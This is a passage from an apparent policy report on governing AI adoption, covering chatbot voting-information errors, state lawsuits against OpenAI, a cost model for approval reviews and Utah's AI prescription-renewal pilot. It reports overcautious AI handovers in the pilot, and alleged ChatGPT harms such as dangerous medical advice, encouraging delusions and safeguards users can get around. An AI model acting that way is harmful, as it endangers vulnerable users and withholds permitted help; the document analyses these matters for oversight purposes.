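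However, the pressure is sometimes to allow a tool. British police chiefs dropped their safeguard against biased facial recognition after forces complained about lost leads. The officers knew about the lost leads, but the people the system was more likely to match wrongly didn't know the chiefs were discussing the safeguard. The pressure depends on which of the people who lose out can complain. Staff usually press for tools that save them time, so a committee is most likely to be too cautious about tools that mainly benefit patients or the public.

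Default access may only postpone the fear of blame until the first scandal, when managers are under pressure to shut down a tool quickly and have little evidence about which of its uses were sound. A committee with a deadline and a duty to estimate what people would lose if it refused access might do better than a slow committee or a hurried ban.

### Are mistakes found and corrected?

Default access means accepting that some uses will go wrong and relying on people to notice and correct them. Elections are a demanding test of this approach, because a correction that arrives after the deadline is useless to the voter.

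In October 2026 the Dewey Square Group, working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, tested how seven chatbots and AI search tools answered real questions from voters. The American broadcaster NPR reported the findings on 2 November, the day before the midterm elections. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises the report, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or out of date. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline or voting on the wrong day. Anthropic's Claude was wrong one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. For one Michigan district, Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones.

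McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had got similar results through the ordinary website. OpenAI also disputed some of the findings, and Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

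The Dewey Square Group found the mistakes, and at least one supplier says it has acted on them, much as supporters of gradual release would predict. A supplier can also correct an online product for all its users at once, which no employer could do by retraining staff. But the group found the mistakes by choosing a task and checking the answers, which is what an approver would do before opening a domain. Ordinary users would have struggled to find them, since a wrong deadline looks just like a right one. The large differences between chatbots suggest that a simple comparison beforehand would have helped an organisation, such as an election office choosing an assistant for its website, to avoid the worst ones.

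The error rates do not show that chatbots left voters worse informed overall. People who don't ask a chatbot may ask a friend or rely on an old leaflet, and either can be wrong too. But an official body that offers a chatbot's answers under its own name would have to meet a higher standard than a friend.

### Leaving the worst uses to the law

Thierer would rely on targeted law to deal with abuses, and much existing law applies to AI without mentioning it. Fraud committed with a chatbot is still illegal, and a hospital owes its patients the same duty of care whatever software its doctors use. On this view, an internal approval process mostly repeats work that legislators and courts have already done. The US military's demand that suppliers permit "any lawful use" of their models rests on similar reasoning.

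Eight American states are testing how far existing law can reach. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI over ChatGPT. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they accuse the company of violating state consumer protection laws, so they did not need a new AI statute to sue. They want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and impose penalties and damages.

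According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states suing OpenAI mainly allege that it made unfounded claims that its products were safe. They say that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and delusions, and promoted, assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also say that users can easily get around some of its safeguards, and that OpenAI released one model after another without enough safety testing, despite insiders' warnings. The states still have to prove all of this. The suits share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are not eight independent investigations.

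OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into ChatGPT. In a statement quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the company cites parental controls, break reminders and protections in the models themselves, while acknowledging that no system can be perfect. It says it will keep working with experts on further safeguards and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies. In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features with stronger restrictions.

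Those features are an example of correction after release, though it took a long time. ChatGPT had been open to the public since late 2022. In December 2025, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children* (Iowa Attorney General, 2025) announced a letter from attorneys general of both parties asking OpenAI and other companies for stronger safeguards. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) called it the first such case by a state. ChatGPT for Teens followed two months later. It is hard to say whether the letter, the lawsuit or OpenAI's own monitoring contributed most to that release. If the states are right about the internal warnings, the company knew of the dangers but was slow to act, and a more gradual release would not have fixed that.

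Some of the states' demands also go well beyond punishing harm. Xinhua reports that they include restricting the development of self-improving AI models unless someone can demonstrate that the models are aligned with human values. The same officials who are using existing law against the company are therefore also asking for a form of prior approval.

The lawsuits concern a product that anyone can use, including children and people in a mental health crisis. An employer that gives trained adults an assistant faces a different and probably smaller risk, so the allegations should not count too heavily against default access at work. But the law has not stopped professionals from going beyond permitted uses. At least one of the Swedish physicians asked ChatGPT for possible diagnoses, although the product had not passed the assessment that European law requires. An employer that leaves such limits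 to the law relies on each employee to know them, and may share the blame when one does not.

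## When is approval worth the wait?

An organisation that waits for a review gives up some of the benefit of a good system but avoids some of the harm from a bad one. The small model below compares the two. The model and its figures are illustrative, and a real hospital would need to use its own figures.

### Comparing the two losses

Suppose a hospital buys a system and nobody knows yet whether it is fit for the domain. Under default access, staff start using it immediately. A fit system brings a benefit every month, while an unfit one does harm every month until somebody notices and stops it, and may also do irreversible harm.

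Under opt-in access, the hospital pays for a review and waits for the result. The review catches most unfit systems but misses some, and it wrongly rejects a few fit ones. The table gives the symbols, with invented values for two tasks.

| Symbol | Meaning | Meeting notes | Medication changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the system is unfit | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| b | Monthly benefit if fit | £20,000 | £20,000 |
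| h | Monthly harm if unfit | £5,000 | £50,000 |
| d | Months before anyone notices | 2 | 6 |
| K | Irreversible harm if unfit | £0 | £2 million |
| T | Months in the planning period | 24 | 24 |
| r | Months of review | 3 | 3 |
| c | Cost of the review | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| s | Chance that the review catches an unfit system | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| f | Chance that the review rejects a fit system | 0.05 | 0.05 |

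The average value of default access is the benefit from a fit system minus the harm from an unfit one, each weighted by its probability:

(1 − p)·b·T − p·(h·d + K)

Under opt-in access, a fit system brings benefits only if it passes, and only for the months that remain. An unfit system does harm only if the review misses it. The average value is therefore:

(1 − p)·(1 − f)·b·(T − r) − p·(1 − s)·(h·d + K) − c

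Subtracting the first expression from the second gives the gain from approval. Opt-in access is better when:

p·s·(h·d + K) > (1 − p)·b·[r + f·(T − r)] + c

The left side is the harm the review prevents. The right side is the benefit lost from fit systems, plus the cost of the review. Waiting always takes away r months of a fit system's benefit, and wrongly rejecting the system takes away the remaining months too. If the review could never catch an unfit system, s would be zero and approval would cause these losses without preventing any harm.

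### Two tasks in one hospital

The hospital wants an assistant to summarise staff meetings. Most mistakes would do little harm, and attendees would soon spot them. The review prevents an average of £800 of harm (0.1 × 0.8 × £10,000). But the hospital loses 4.05 months of benefit, which is the three months of waiting plus 5% of the other 21. Together with the cost of the review, that loss comes to £82,900, so default access is much better. Even if the system were certain to be unfit, the review would prevent only £8,000 of harm and cost £10,000.

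The hospital wants an agent that can change patients' prescriptions. The review now prevents an average of £552,000 of harm, at a total of £66,700 in lost benefit and costs, so requiring approval leaves the hospital £485,300 better off than default access. On average, default access would lose the hospital £354,000, which is worse than a permanent ban, while approval would gain it £131,300. An agent that passed the review would still have about an 8% chance of being unfit, down from 30% before it.

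Most of the difference comes from the irreversible harm. Without it, requiring approval for medication changes would be better by only £5,300, and default access would be better if staff noticed the problem after five months instead of six. Good monitoring can therefore replace approval when harm builds up gradually, but it is a poor replacement when one wrong prescription can cause permanent injury before anyone notices.

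How strict the review is should also depend on the task. Drug regulators face the same choice between approving something bad and rejecting something good. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated how much risk of approving an ineffective drug a regulator should accept, given how deadly the disease is. Their answer was 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, which had no existing therapy, and 1.2% for prostate cancer, compared with the usual standard of 2.5% for both.

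### Use outside the approval

The calculation so far assumes that staff obey the policy. Suppose instead that a share λ of use goes on regardless of the review. Staff may hide this use, so problems with it come to light only after d′ months, where d′ is longer than d. The gain from approval becomes:

(1 − λ)·[p·s·(h·d + K) − (1 − p)·b·(r + f·(T − r))] − c − λ·p·h·(d′ − d)

The first part is the earlier gain before subtracting the cost of the review. It is smaller here because the review affects only some of the use, but the hospital still pays that cost in full. The last part is the extra harm from problems that take longer to notice.

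If 30% of use for medication changes bypassed approval and problems with that use took 12 months to notice, the gain from approval would fall from £485,300 to about £309,700. On these figures, approval remains better until about 83% of use bypasses it.

That result assumes that the irreversible harm is proportional to use, as it might be if each prescription carried a small separate risk. But one unapproved user might be enough to leak the hospital's entire patient database. If any unapproved use of an unfit system caused the full £2 million of harm, the review would prevent none of it, and approval would be worse than default access by about £26,300. For harms like this, the hospital has to stop the unapproved use as well as review the system.

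### The value of waiting

Economists have studied this kind of choice since the 1970s, starting with land use. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers irreversible decisions about development. An owner who preserves a valley this year can still build on it next year, but cannot restore it after building. If the owner will soon know more about what the valley is worth, preserving it has an extra value that a comparison of average benefits leaves out. The OECD defines this "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

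Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later applied similar reasoning to business investment. A firm is considering a factory whose cost it can't recover, and next year it will know whether the price of its product has risen or fallen. Building now may be profitable on average, but waiting lets the firm build only if the price rises. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) shows that the two theories are mathematically equivalent. In both, the value of waiting is the expected gain from choosing after the facts are known instead of choosing now based on averages.

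For example, if the hospital had to decide on the medication agent now and could never change its mind, it would refuse the agent and gain nothing. If it could wait three months and then know for certain whether the agent was fit, it would have a 70% chance of 21 months of benefit, so waiting for perfect information would be worth £294,000 on average. The imperfect review provides £141,300 of that value, before subtracting its own cost.

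Waiting for approval can be worthwhile even when immediate use would bring a gain on average. If the chance that the agent was unfit were 10% instead of 30%, default access would bring an average gain of £202,000, but approval would still be worth £101,100 more. A manager who asked only whether the agent was likely to do more good than harm would therefore grant access too early.

Fisher points out that waiting has value only if the decision-maker learns something in the meantime and can still act on it. Leaving an application unread for three months defeats the purpose of a review, because nobody learns anything during the delay. A review also has little value if a hospital already depends too heavily on the system to reject it.

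Irreversibility does not always justify delay. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) stress in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher never treated it as ruling out action. It reduces the expected benefit of acting, which the decision-maker must still weigh against the costs.

Medical statisticians use similar calculations to decide whether a prediction model needs more testing. *Value of Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models* (2022) examined a model that predicts death after a heart attack. The existing evidence favoured using the model but left some uncertainty about whether that was the best choice. Across all US heart attacks, the expected loss from this uncertainty was equivalent to missing 400 true cases or raising 19,600 extra false alarms a year. A follow-up, *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation* (2024), argues that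 researchers should decide whether to run another study based on whether the information is worth the investment.

### When only use reveals the harm

The value of waiting depends on whether people can learn about the system without using it. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish between information people can get without going ahead with a project and information they can get only by going ahead. Biologists can study the medicinal value of wild plants without clearing the land, but an oil company may have to drill to find out whether a site contains enough oil. The case for at least some development is stronger when people can learn the answer only by going ahead.

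In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) applies this to AI. In Gans's model, people discover harm only by using AI, and wider use makes discovery more likely. Suppose the harm would be four times the benefit and there are two equally important periods. Without learning, adopting AI is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below 25%. If full use in the first period reveals any harm and people can then stop, adoption is worthwhile up to a 40% chance. (The condition printed in Gans's draft has a sign reversed, which would give 67%.) If people cannot stop, Gans finds a stronger case for caution, and partial adoption may be best.

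*Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2023) reaches a related result for regulators who can learn about an activity only after allowing it. The regulator should block the activity in advance only if it would do more harm than good on average and undoing it later would be costly enough. This rule would allow the medication agent with a 10% chance of being unfit, since its average value is positive. The hospital model favours approval instead because it assumes that a review can find problems before anyone uses the agent. With a 10% chance of unfitness, approval is worthwhile only if the review catches more than about 36% of unfit systems.

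Ottaviani and Wickelgren also warn that a firm may deliberately make an activity harder to undo. They give the example of Facebook, which made a later break-up more expensive by starting to integrate WhatsApp with its own platform. A supplier that ties an agent closely to a hospital's record system could likewise make the agent harder to remove, whatever its motive.

A hospital can also combine the two kinds of learning by testing the medication agent on old prescriptions, then using it on one ward to see how pharmacists respond to its changes. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) compares immediate deployment, a limited pilot and waiting. In its model, a pilot is better than waiting only if the skills and knowledge the organisation gains are worth more than the pilot costs. Tewari, who works at an investment firm, also finds that rapid progress in AI can make full deployment now less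 attractive when a system installed today would gain little from later improvements. The hospital model keeps the monthly benefit constant, so it leaves out this effect.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies how fast a regulator should let a firm scale up a technology when people learn both from using it and as time passes. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend capping each step according to the evidence so far. They prove that this gives the best worst-case guarantee when the regulator doesn't know what the firm knows or how much risk it wants to take. Their proof assumes that scaling up is irreversible, so it is more relevant to medication changes than to meeting notes.

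### Unknown chances and unknown harm

The hospital would rarely know p, the chance that the system is unfit, but it may not need an exact figure. With the other medication figures unchanged, approval is better whenever p is above about 5%. A trial can help by putting an upper limit on the error rate. K, the irreversible harm, is harder to estimate because the worst harms may be too rare to appear in a trial. K can also decide the result, since if p were 10%, approval would be better only if K exceeded about £736,000.

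The chance of wrongly rejecting a good system is also hard to measure. The American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026) reports that a committee at CommonSpirit Health, a system of 150 hospitals, has rejected 17 proposed uses of AI. Nobody can tell from that number how many would have worked, since a rejected system produces no results.

Uncertainty about p is sometimes a reason to try a system. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2014) argue that people choosing between two risks of the same expected size should prefer the less well-understood one if they can learn over several periods, because they can continue if the risk proves small and stop if it proves large. This works well for meeting notes, but stopping the medication agent would not help a patient it had already injured.

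*Adaptive Minimax-Regret Treatment Choice, With Application To Drug Approval* (Manski, 2007) proposes that a regulator allow limited sales of a drug while long-term trials continue, permit more as the evidence improves, and make a final decision once there is enough. The proposal aims to limit the regret from a wrong choice when nobody knows which treatment is better. By the same reasoning, a hospital could use an agent for a small share of patients, provided it could bear the worst result for that share.

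### Harm and benefit to other people

The calculation also depends on whose losses the hospital counts. If the hospital paid for only a tenth of the harm from medication errors, and patients and their families bore the rest, approval would save the hospital £55,200 but cost £66,700. The hospital would therefore choose default access, even though approval would leave everyone £485,300 better off in total.

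Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find the same problem across an economy. Firms adopt a new technology too quickly when they bear only part of the damage, and the industries that adopt it first may not be those where it is safest. If regulators cannot set a separate tax for each industry, the paper finds that it may help to bar the technology from the most harmful uses until the risk has fallen. This amounts to opt-in access for those uses. The model assumes that people learn about the danger over time, however little they use the technology, an assumption that Gans disputes.

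Hospitals can overlook benefits to other people too. If £20,000 a month includes only the staff time that the agent saves, it leaves out any improvement in patients' treatment. Default access would be the better choice only if the total benefit exceeded about £191,000 a month. That would be hard to reach by saving time, but perhaps not by preventing many serious errors.

### Queues

The model treats review time as fixed, but applications may arrive faster than a committee can decide them. Elion's *New Report Finds Health Systems Overwhelmed by AI Demand* drew on a survey and interviews with leaders from more than 20 American health systems. It found that nearly three applications arrived for every two decided, and that over 75% of the systems had the equivalent of two or fewer full-time staff running the process. Elion helps hospitals vet technology, so it has an interest in the finding.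 *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment*, a systematic review, also found that most hospitals lack the resources to govern AI adequately.

Suppose a committee receives six applications a month and decides four. After a year, 24 applications are waiting, which is six months' work, so the total wait for a three-month review becomes nine months. The average gain from putting the medication agent through approval falls from £131,300 to £51,500. Once the total wait passes about 13 months, which would happen before the end of the second year, the hospital would do better to refuse the agent outright.

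Faster reviews help only if they remain thorough. According to AHA, Intermountain Health, a system of 33 hospitals, aims to go from idea to decision in 30 days by having a separate team for each area of work. Cutting the medication review from three months to one would add £26,600 to the gain from approval. But if the shorter review caught 75% of unfit systems instead of 80%, the hospital would be slightly worse off than with the three-month review.

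Removing applications that don't need a full review may be a better way to shorten the queue. If a third of all applications were for uses like meeting notes, and the hospital opened those uses by default, the committee would receive four applications a month and decide four. The queue would stop growing, and the committee could give the medication agent its full three months.

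## How is a domain defined and opened?

The US state of Utah has opened a real but narrower version of the medication domain imagined in the last calculation. A company called Doctronic uses an AI system there to renew prescriptions that a clinician has already written. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes this as the first state-approved programme in the country to let AI legally take part in decisions about renewals. According to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), Utah waived its rules for the pilot, and the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines and medical devices, has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

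Utah published the contract, so anyone can see how the state defined the domain, what evidence it asked for, and how it can widen or close the domain later.

### What an approval contains

The wording of an approval matters as much as the decision to grant it. An approval for "clinical support" would have let the nurse ask about triage. A usable approval settles eleven points. The table shows how Utah settled them in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft" in its title.

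| Point | Utah's answer |
|---|---|
| Setting | Doctronic's web application, for residents of Utah |
| Users | Patients who have proved their identity |
| Tasks | Renewing an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days |
| Data | The patient's answers, a photograph of the label or bottle, and prescription records |
| Actions allowed | Sending the renewal to a pharmacy, at first only after a physician's review |
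| Exclusions | Controlled drugs, new prescriptions, changes of treatment, and any medicine not on a list of about 190 |
| Handing over to a person | Conflicting information, a complex case, possible complications, or a request from the patient or pharmacist |
| Evidence | Rates of agreement with physicians, handovers and complaints, in monthly reports |
| Owner | The state office and the licensing division sign, Doctronic monitors the system, and each prescription carries a physician's name |
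| Expiry | After 12 months, unless the state grants an extension |
| Withdrawal | The state can end the agreement at any time and for any reason |

Explicit exclusions are useful even though opt-in access already prohibits whatever the approval leaves out, because people may interpret an approval's wording too broadly. A company could argue that renewing a prescription at a slightly lower dose is still a renewal, and Utah's ban on changes of treatment rules out that argument in advance.

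An expiry date makes continued access opt-in too. Without one, an approval lasts until somebody objects, which may never happen if nobody reviews it.

Utah's answer on ownership is its weakest. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the physician named on each prescription as an accountable practitioner and states that the licensing standards for these physicians are unchanged. Under the agreement, however, the licensing division does not enforce several rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a physician whose only role in a renewal is as the named prescriber. Patients can still sue, but a physician who never sees the case and faces no professional discipline for it has little reason to look for mistakes, so in practice most of the responsibility falls on the company.

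Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now expects a long application for a medical use. Its *Regulatory Relief Process* calls for a short proposal, then one of 20 to 50 pages or more that outside clinical and technical reviewers read. The company also supplies a working version of its system for the office to try to break, along with its test cases, privacy policy and insurance details. A hospital that wants to open meeting notes to AI could settle the same eleven points on one page.

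### Conditions and purposes

Engineers of automated vehicles define a domain as the set of conditions in which a driving system is specifically designed to function. SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, calls this the operational design domain. The conditions can include geography, weather, time of day and the presence or absence of particular kinds of road or traffic. Two later standards, the British PAS 1883 and the international ISO 34503, list the attributes that a definition should cover, grouped into scenery (such as road types and junctions), environmental conditions (such as rain, fog and light) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the vehicle's own movement).

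A designer might limit a car to driving itself on motorways with a central barrier, in daylight, with no more than light rain, at up to 80 kilometres an hour. The car can check most of these conditions while moving. Under J3016, when the conditions no longer hold, a level 3 system asks the driver to take over, while a level 4 system must be able to reach a safe state without a driver's help, for example by stopping.

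Product law starts from a product's intended purpose. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, this is the use the manufacturer states on the label and in the instructions, sales material and clinical evaluation. Because sales material counts, a manufacturer takes a legal risk if it advertises broader uses to hospitals than it describes to regulators. The EU's AI Act has a similar definition that adds the specific context and conditions of use. It also uses the term "reasonably foreseeable misuse" for uses outside the intended purpose that a supplier ought to expect, which would probably include the nurse's question about triage.

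A good approval needs both a purpose and conditions. A purpose such as "renewing routine prescriptions" doesn't specify which prescriptions are routine. Conditions can specify that, but they don't establish what people may do with the output. For example, the same ranked list of patients could be used in a training exercise or to set the actual order of treatment. A supplier's stated purpose for a general-purpose assistant is usually too broad to help, so the deployer has to write a narrower one.

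Conditions are most useful when software can check them, as it can with some of those in Utah's agreement. For example, the system must pass a case to a physician if prescription records show a newer prescription with a different dose. Other conditions are vague, such as the requirement to hand over when clinical complexity exceeds "predetermined safety thresholds". The agreement does not give the thresholds, so an outsider can't tell whether the system follows them.

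### How the pilot works

A patient creates an account, proves their identity through an outside service and photographs the old label or pill bottle. The system matches the name, reads the drug and dose, and checks them against Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. The patient then says what the medicine is for and whether it is working, and answers questions about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and laboratory tests. Finally, the system applies clinical guidelines and either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a physician.

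The agreement sets out three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before the pharmacy receives it. For the next 1,000, a physician reviews every decision afterwards. From then on, physicians review between 5% and 10% of renewals each month. The system's authority grows with each phase, while the drug list and the task stay the same. The largest step is from the first phase to the second, because a mistake can then reach a patient before any physician has seen it.

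Accounts of the pilot's first phase differ. In January, the law firm Hooper Lundy wrote in *Utah Launches Nation's First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026) that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. The signed agreement has no such rule and sets a total of 250 patients. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the pilot was originally going to advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but each group of medicines now advances separately, once physicians have reviewed 250 prescriptions in that group.

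### The first five months

The state released its first results in May 2026. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended a renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician, for instance because the patient needed new laboratory tests. Physicians thought 31% of these handovers were overcautious. The office welcomed caution in a new system and said it was in no hurry to reduce that caution.

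News reports give two figures for how often physicians agreed with the AI's recommendation to renew a prescription, 91% and 97%. Both come from the state's data sheet, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* explains the difference. The first physician agreed in 91% of cases and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, in the other 9%. A second physician reviewed the disputed cases and thought the AI had gathered enough information in about two-thirds of them, so at least one physician approved the renewal in 97% of all cases.

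The 91% is the fairer measure because the second physician looked only at cases that counted against the AI, so a second opinion could raise its score but never lower it. Another physician might have questioned some of the renewals the first one approved. Both figures depend on information the AI collected, so a reviewer could easily miss a symptom the AI never asked about. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has since started an independent review.

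Which of the two figures is used could decide whether a domain widens. Doctronic's agreement lists the rate of agreement with physicians as a benchmark but sets no pass mark. The state has since written a stricter rule for pilots in which AI can start certain treatments, such as creams for mild acne. These pilots can apply for lighter review only if they have at least 95% agreement and the AI has never failed to stop when the rules required it. Under that rule, Doctronic would fail if judged by the first figure and pass if judged by the second. An approval therefore has to define both its measure and its threshold before anyone has seen the results.

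Physicians disagree with each other, so nobody should expect them to agree with the AI 100% of the time. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree among themselves. That would be a good result, but to establish it properly, two physicians would have to judge the same random cases without seeing each other's answers or the AI's recommendation. The office now expects companies to publish a measured rate of disagreement between human reviewers alongside the rate for the AI.

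The pilot has produced much less evidence of benefit. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months after launch, says that most measures of benefit belong to later phases. Physicians were still reviewing every case in phase one, so it could not have saved them much time.

### How much 250 cases can show

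The same status report records no serious safety incidents. How reassuring this is depends on the number of cases, and statisticians have a simple way to work it out, called the rule of three.

Suppose each case has the same chance p of a serious error, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, a clean record would be very unlikely. The highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record is the one that would produce it 5% of the time:

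(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If an evaluator finds no serious errors in n cases, they can be 95% confident that the true rate of serious errors is below about 3/n. This upper limit is 1.2% for 250 cases and 0.3% for 1,000. The true rate may be far lower, but a system that made no serious errors in the 250 cases of phase one could still make about 12 among the next 1,000 patients, who receive their medicine before a physician checks the decision. If the system later renewed 100,000 prescriptions a year, a rate of 0.3% would mean 300 serious errors a year.

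A single error changes the limit considerably. One serious error in 250 cases raises it from 1.2% to about 1.9%.

The limit applies to the mix of cases in the sample, not to each medicine. If the 250 cases were spread evenly over the 190 medicines, each medicine would have about 1.3 cases. The approximation fails for such small numbers, but the exact formula gives a limit of 95% for a medicine with one clean case, so that case is almost no evidence about the medicine. In practice, common drugs would fill most of the sample and many others might not appear. To get the limit below 1.2% for every medicine, physicians would have to review 250 cases of each, or 47,500 in total.

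That would be excessive if most errors came from steps that every renewal shares, such as reading a label or checking an identity. In that case, a clean record of renewing blood pressure pills would be some evidence of how safely the system would renew thyroid pills, but much weaker evidence about errors specific to one drug, such as failing to ask about bleeding before renewing a blood thinner.

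Utah's change to 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines is a sensible compromise, though its effect depends on how the medicines are grouped. The agreement's drug list sorts medicines into about nine classes, and one of them contains aspirin as well as apixaban and rivaroxaban, two stronger blood thinners. If the state uses those classes, that group could reach 250 with very few prescriptions for apixaban or rivaroxaban. A shorter list would be a simpler remedy. Utah's other prescribing pilots have lists as short as about 20 medicines, so 250 prescriptions would average 12 or 13 for each medicine.

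The rule also holds only if reviewers recognise every serious error and the system stays the same, and neither is certain here. Some harm from a wrong renewal would appear only months later. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals now that physicians have called some handovers overcautious. This change may well be an improvement, but a clean record from before it would be weaker evidence about the changed system.

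### The licensing board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state on 20 April to suspend the pilot immediately. It had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. The board argued that renewing a prescription is a medical decision, in which a clinician checks whether the dose is still right, whether the drug still works, and whether there are side effects or new interactions. Without these checks, a patient could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

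The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) said that a licensed physician was still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, and that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. It also said that the AI has to make the same checks the board listed, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. Officials invited the board to examine the data and future proposals.

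This was a good answer for phase one, in which a physician reviews each recommendation before it can hurt anyone, but a weaker one for phases two and three. It also did not explain why the state had left the board out, even though Doctronic had described the pilot in its proposal as a chance for the board to learn and had promised to share the results with the board.

The board compared the AI with a careful physician, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026) points out that clinicians often approve renewals from a queue with limited individual review. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of a non-controlled medicine without the prescriber's authorisation. The memo also cites an estimate linking missed medication to about 125,000 American deaths a year. Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, attributes about 30% of the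 problem to difficulty in getting a prescription, including its cost, so easier renewals could prevent only some of those deaths.

Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) notes that physicians also use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in and check on other health problems. The agreement partly protects this practice by limiting the number of renewals before a patient must see a clinician.

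In response to such criticism, the May memo proposed tightening the domain by removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and adding questions about bleeding before any renewal of apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel. It also proposed that Doctronic delete a clause in its terms of service denying liability for medical malpractice. The state has since removed flecainide from the list, along with butalbital, a barbiturate found in some headache pills.

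The office was less strict about access to medical records. Critics wanted the AI to see a patient's full record, which may contain laboratory results and diagnoses that prescription records leave out. The office considered requiring this, but recommended that Doctronic only encourage patients to share the full record and ask those who decline why. It noted that about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and that a strict rule could exclude some of the people the pilot might help most.

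The concern about access is reasonable, but the office's other main argument is not very convincing. The memo claims that full records would add little safety because the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the list includes metformin, a diabetes drug for which the memo describes kidney results as relevant. The memo also proposes a blood test within 30 days of the first renewal of chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug.

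Relations between the board and the office have improved, and they now have a joint working group that reviews new proposals before approval. The slides for the board mention about 40 such proposals, so the group could soon face the same queue as a hospital committee. Other doctors remain uneasy. In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by physicians.

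### Widening a domain

In November 2026 OpenAI adopted a sequence for its own models similar to the one the six cyber security agencies advise for agents. It requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. Most organisations could do the same by opening a system first to a few trained users, then to a department, then to everyone.

Widening one part of a domain at a time makes it easier to identify the cause of a problem. Utah's phases reduce review while the task stays the same, so a rise in errors after phase two begins would point to the lighter review. Pavelle hopes to add more medicines later, including injectable drugs for diabetes. If the state added them while reducing review, it would struggle to tell which change had caused a problem.

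Widening should also depend on results rather than dates. In Utah's pilots, a company that misses a benchmark has to stay in its current phase, and moving from phase one to phase two also requires the office's approval. This gives a company a reason to make its system agree with physicians, but also a reason to choose a flattering measure of agreement. Phased approval therefore requires independent checks of the figures.

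A less obvious danger is that a domain can widen without anyone approving it. Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor quoted by TechTarget, warns that once an organisation has accepted a system, its supplier may be able to change it significantly without the scrutiny it first received. Doctronic's agreement requires the office's written consent for changes to the proposal, but the proposal provides for "continuous system optimization". A stricter approval would list the changes that need new tests, such as a new underlying model or a lower threshold for approving renewals.

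### Closing a domain

An approval can include a rule for when the domain will close, so that nobody has to persuade others to close it during a crisis. British police chiefs had no such rule for facial recognition. In Utah's newer treatment pilots, a company must report a severe injury, a data breach or a critical failure within 24 hours. The report immediately suspends the AI's authority to act alone, and physicians go back to reviewing every case.

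Doctronic's agreement is looser. It requires the company to report any harm it learns of, but sets no deadline and no automatic pause. If the company breaks its obligations, it can propose a remedy, and the agreement ends if the office finds the remedy inadequate. The state can also cancel for any reason, which partly makes up for this, but officials have to decide to do so.

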